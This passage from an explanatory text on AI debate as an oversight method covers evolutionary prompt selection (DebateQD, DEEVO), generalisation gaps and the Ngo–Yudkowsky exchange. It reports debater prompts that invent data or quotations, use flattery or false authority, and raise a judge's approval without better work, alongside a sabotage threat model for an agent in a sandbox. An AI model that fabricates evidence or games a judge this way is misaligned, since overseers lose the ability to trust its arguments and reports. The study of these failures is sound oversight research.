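None of the experiments tests the third claim. The sketch proposes to keep holding debates about the model's work while it is in use, and to keep retraining it on the verdicts. Training would then continue to revise the model's answers between debates, but the model would also continue to have opportunities to exploit the judge.

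The fourth claim depends on where the model works. In the sketch, the agent runs for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a research paper, and then the developers reset everything. If the agent takes 1,000 actions and 1% of them are bad, each run contains about ten bad actions. That is tolerable only if sabotage would take many more and the agent can't coordinate its errors across runs. The sketch concludes that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind, and it doesn't cover settings where a single error could be disastrous.

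## Evolving debate strategies by selection

Developers can also change how a debater argues by rewriting its prompt instead of adjusting its weights through reinforcement learning. In evolutionary selection, they make prompts compete, discard the losers, and have a language model write variations on the winners.

One generation works as follows:

1. Copies of one model debate in pairs, each following a different prompt.
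2. A judge picks the winner of each debate.
3. The system turns the results into ratings and removes the lowest-rated prompts.
4. A language model reads the surviving prompts and writes new ones in the same style.
5. The survivors and the new prompts enter the next tournament.

Suppose a debater has to argue that there are nine primes up to 20 and is prompted to use statistics. If it keeps losing, selection discards that prompt, and a later prompt might be to list the numbers one by one. As with reinforcement learning on assigned answers, the debater still defends nine but argues for it differently. If the developers then remove the prompt, the model behaves as it did before.

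### Seven families of persuasion

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version of this method called DebateQD. As in the earlier hidden-story experiments, two debaters defend opposite answers to a question about a text that the judge can't see. The debaters, the judge and the model that writes new prompts are all copies of the same Qwen 2.5 model. The researchers tested versions with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters.

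"QD" stands for *quality-diversity evolution*, a search that keeps the best candidates of several kinds instead of only the best overall. If appeals to statistics won early on, an ordinary search might fill the population with them, and the debaters would then face only one kind of opponent. DebateQD instead keeps an archive of seven families, each starting with five prompts.

| Family | One of its starting prompts |
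|---|---|
| Rationality | "You use logical deduction to win debates" |
| Social proof | "Argue that your point of view is a scientist's consensus" |
| Authority | "You're the thesis director of your opponent" |
| Liking | "Use flattery towards your interlocutor" |
| Emotional appeal | "Your father just died yesterday" |
| Deception | "You invent data" |
| Inept persuasion | "You use incoherent arguments" |

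Prompts from all families compete against each other in the tournament, but survival is decided within each family. In every generation, each family loses its worse half, except the inept family, which loses its better half. This exception lets the researchers check that the ratings can identify bad strategies. The inept family's average rating fell from an initial 400 to below 300.

The tournament is Swiss-style, as in chess, so each prompt meets opponents with similar records. With 35 prompts this takes six rounds, or about 100 matches, where playing every possible pair would take 595. In each match, both prompts defend the right answer and the wrong one, speaking first and second. The system adds up how strongly the judge favoured each prompt across these four arrangements. It then fits Elo ratings so that the chance of prompt *i* beating prompt *j* is

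1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400)),

where *R*ᵢ and *R*ⱼ are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning.

After 20 generations, the evolved prompts outside the inept family had an average rating of 544, compared with 412 for prompts that a model wrote from the same starting examples without selection. A gap of that size corresponds to winning about 68% of debates. The evolved prompts were also 24% more varied, on a measure of how much their texts differed in meaning.

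Prompts within a family can become similar even when the families differ from one another. The deception family began with five different tricks. In the sample from generation 20, all five prompts told the debater to pose as a leading authority, and most told it to stress how many people agreed. Those tactics belong to the authority and social proof families. The system tells the prompt-writing model to stay within a family, but this instruction evidently doesn't keep the families very distinct.

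### Persuasion against truth

The main experiment compares selection for persuasion with selection for truth. When Reedi and colleagues select for persuasion, they rate each prompt by its success in winning debates. When they select for truth, they rate prompts in pairs. The two debaters still defend opposite answers, but the pair succeeds if the judge picks the correct answer. Each question also has a difficulty rating, so a pair's rating falls less when it fails on a hard question.

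The truth version keeps the same debate rules but changes more than the objective, although Reedi and colleagues describe the objective as the only change. It also evolves pairs of prompts instead of single prompts, and the prompt-writing model is asked for truth-seeking debaters instead of persuasive ones. Some of the difference in results could come from these two changes.

The researchers took the 15 highest-rated strategies from each population and measured their *generalisation gap*:

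gap = performance on the training questions − performance on new questions.

A large positive gap suggests *overfitting*, meaning the strategies work better on the training questions than on others. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points.

| Questions in each set | 7B, persuasion | 7B, truth | 32B, persuasion | 32B, truth | 72B, persuasion | 72B, truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
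| 3 | −2.27 | 11.67 | 1.52 | 3.33 | −7.11 | 2.59 |
| 5 | −2.77 | 4.67 | −1.92 | 0.00 | −2.27 | −6.00 |
| 10 | −1.08 | 4.75 | 0.04 | 2.45 | −0.71 | 2.33 |
| 100 | −0.37 | 0.22 | −0.29 | −1.90 | −0.41 | 2.77 |

The persuasion gap is lower than the truth gap in ten of the twelve comparisons. The paper's headline figure, a gap "up to 13.94%" smaller, is the difference between −2.27 and 11.67 for the 7B model. It comes from the smallest sample, which has three training questions and three new ones. With 100 questions, the persuasion gap is lower by 0.6 points for the 7B model and 3.2 points for the 72B model, but higher by 1.6 points for the 32B model.

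The 95% intervals for the main comparison run from −5.28 to 1.19 for persuasion and from 3.33 to 18.89 for truth. They don't overlap, but they come from resampling the selected strategies, not the questions. If one set of three questions happened to be easier than the other, the intervals wouldn't reflect that.

Negative gaps are also hard to interpret. If a strategy does better on new questions than on the ones it trained on, the new questions were probably easier for it, which doesn't mean it avoided overfitting especially well. Yet most of the 9.70-point advantage for the 72B model with three questions comes from a gap of −7.11, which is further from zero than truth's gap of 2.59.

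More basically, it's unclear exactly what the persuasion figures measure. In the bachelor's thesis behind the paper, *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, Reedi defines the gap in terms of accuracy. But the thesis also describes a final evaluation in which every selected strategy met every other, scored by win rate for persuasion and accuracy for truth. If 15 strategies play only each other, each win is another strategy's loss, so their average win rate is 50% on any set of questions, and the average gap would be zero whatever the strategies had learned. Eleven of the twelve persuasion gaps are within three points of zero, which roughly fits this explanation, but the twelfth, −7.11, does not.

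### Less overfitting or better answers?

Even if the gaps all measure accuracy, a strategy with a small gap can still perform badly. A strategy that leads the judge to the right answer on 90% of training questions and 80% of new ones has a gap of ten percentage points. One that does so on 60% of each has no gap but is worse. A judge who tossed a coin would also have an average gap of zero.

The important measure is accuracy on new questions, but there is little evidence about it. Reedi and colleagues write that persuasion "frequently matches or exceeds" truth on new questions, but they show the accuracies only in a chart without numerical values. The corresponding chart in the thesis covers only the three-question condition. The result therefore offers some evidence of less overfitting when there are very few training questions, but little evidence of better answers.

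For the 7B model with ten questions, prompts with higher persuasion ratings also led to more accurate verdicts on new questions, with a correlation of 0.892. This supports Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters can help a judge. But the comparison includes the inept family, which was bad by design, so part of the correlation may arise only because incoherent debaters are both unpersuasive and unhelpful.

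Selecting for persuasion also seems to matter less when debaters cooperate. Jiang and colleagues chose the most persuasive of four responses in their collaborative protocol. The number of correct answers out of 126 went from 85 to 89 with GPT-4o and from 85 to 84 with Claude.

### Evolving prompts for the task itself

In DEEVO, which Nair, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Tournament of Prompts*, the prompts tell a model how to do a task, such as handling a customer's complaint. Two prompts each produce a response. The model then debates over three rounds which response is better and gives a verdict. Because selection acts on the prompts that produce the responses, it can change the responses as well as the arguments.

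DEEVO also uses the debate transcript to write new prompts. A model reads the criticisms and combines the strong parts of both prompts into a new one, and DEEVO then edits 40% of the new prompts further. New prompts start with a rating of 1,000 and need several matches to catch up with established ones, so the system reserves some places for them.

Nair and colleagues used DEEVO to evolve ten prompts over five generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On ABCD, a test of customer-service decisions, the model scored 83.7% with the evolved prompt, compared with 68.5% without an optimised prompt and 77.3% with the best competing method. When a judge read the answers once instead of following a debate, DEEVO's score fell to 74.1%. On a set of navigation puzzles, DEEVO scored 97.0% and the best competing method 97.2%. The selection process never used the correct answers, so the ABCD result is fairly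 good evidence that debate can identify better prompts.

The ratings themselves are a weaker guide to accuracy, with a correlation of only 0.137 for the average rating and 0.156 for the highest. The rise in average ratings over the generations, which the paper also cites, would happen even if no prompt improved. Each match moves points from the loser to the winner, which leaves the average unchanged, and dropping the lowest-rated prompts then raises it. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that the model's own criteria may drift away from what users want, and that DEEVO has no reliable rule for when to stop.

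Later work has extended competitive selection. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) uses it to train the model itself, and reports better results from choosing opponents dynamically than from fixed pairings or absolute scores. *UPA* (2026), which cites DEEVO, searches a branching tree of prompts without using labelled answers.

### Did reasoning evolve to win arguments?

Reedi and colleagues suggest why debaters might learn more when strategies are selected for persuasion than for truth. A strategy selected for truth can succeed by conveying a few known answers, while a persuasive debater has to give reasons and anticipate replies, which should also help on other questions. They cite Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that people reason mainly to justify themselves to others and to evaluate what others tell them.

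Richard Ngo's *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021) had used the same theory to defend AI debate. In the first version of his defense, human reasoning evolved mainly to win arguments, which would explain why people are so overconfident in their own claims. Yet people can still use that reasoning to do science, so Ngo concluded that debate might also lead to the truth even if its training incentives aren't quite right.

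Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, replied that the evolutionary claim "seems obviously false". Suppose everyone in a tribe responds to appeals to authority, and one person is born who is the first to also follow a better kind of argument, such as one from statistics. That person can't win anyone over with statistics, which nobody else finds convincing, and may misjudge what will persuade the others. Yudkowsky concluded that the new ability must have spread because it was useful for something other than persuasion. He added that if arguments only served to sway people, there would be no reason for the convincing ones to help anyone build a spaceship.

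Ngo agreed with this and edited his post. On reflection, he thinks reasoning developed through a contest in which speakers tried to convince listeners, and listeners tried to tell which arguments were right.

In DebateQD, only the debaters' side of that contest adapts. Their prompts evolve for 20 generations, while the judge keeps the same weights and instructions and is not penalized for accepting a false claim. Ngo's revised argument gives some reason to expect good reasoning when judges improve along with debaters, but much less when debaters adapt to a judge that never changes.

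Yudkowsky's second objection would apply even to a judge as good as a person. People developed their ability to recognise good arguments in response to persuasion by other people, so a much more powerful search will find arguments that fool them. He writes a measured score as *U* = *V* + *D*, where *V* is the true quality and *D* is the error. If *V* and *D* are independent, each follows a bell curve centred on zero, and *D* has ten times the variance of *V*, then arguments that score 11 have an average true quality of 1. Selecting the highest-scoring arguments still finds better ones than average, but their high scores come mostly from error.

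Ngo accepted this too. He hoped that debate would let people reliably judge more complex arguments, and that it would fail only after helping to solve the alignment problem. He said he had no strong intuition about whether that hope was justified.

### A judge who believes invented quotations

To see how a judge's fixed bias affects selection, suppose the judge can't see the text and believes invented quotations. When both debaters quote the text accurately, the judge picks the right answer 70% of the time. Invented quotations don't help the debater with the right answer, who already has real ones, but they triple the odds of winning for the debater with the wrong answer, from 3:7 to 9:7. That debater's chance of winning rises from 30% to about 56%.

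A debater prompted to invent quotations when necessary now faces one with a careful prompt. The first debater wins 70% of the time when it has the right answer and 56% when it has the wrong one, an average of 63%, so selection for persuasion will spread its prompt through the population. Once both debaters use that prompt, the judge is right only 44% of the time. Selection for truth would have kept the careful prompt, but it requires knowing the right answers.

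Keeping seven families wouldn't prevent this, because an emotional prompt can tell a debater to invent quotations as easily as a logical one can, and the same judge would reward both. All seven styles of argument in the archive would end up using invented quotations. A varied population might include a debater that is good at exposing them, but that helps only if the judge believes that debater. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), people's ratings of texts from this kind of archive broadly agreed with the AI judge's, but some of the search methods had produced texts that exploited the judge.

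In an example DebateQD run with the 7B model and 100 questions, rationality led for most of the run, but deception overtook it in the last two generations, which may be a warning sign. Reedi and colleagues say that developers shouldn't select for persuasion alone because doing so can encourage deception. The thesis also acknowledges that the method assumes a neutral judge.

Prompts can also exploit a judge in practice. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a prompt change that raised a judge's approval of the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt copied the vocabulary the judge favoured, and the system became no more precise at identifying defects. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports similar mimicry in production systems, along with fixed, rule-based checks that contained it. Developers can read an evolved prompt and go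 back to an earlier version, which is much harder with behaviour stored in a model's weights. But Wahi warns that a small change in wording can have large and unexpected effects.

Selecting for persuasion can also reward honest arguments. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to act as prosecutors and persuade a model juror to convict, using evidence from historical trials. Logical arguments were among the tactics associated with success, but so were fabrication and misrepresentation. With an initially doubtful juror, the average number of fabricated claims per trial rose from about one to more than six. The trials had no defence lawyer to object, so a debate might do better if the judge can tell which side is right.

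Using more varied judges doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model to give answers to school mathematics problems that it would itself approve as judge, in a format that kept it from reasoning at length. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. A panel of models from three families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree.

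Changing how the judge worked made a much larger difference. The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when Zhou told it to recompute the answer while looking at the model's solution, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. This remedy wouldn't work in DebateQD, because the judge can't read the text and so can't work out an answer before the debate.
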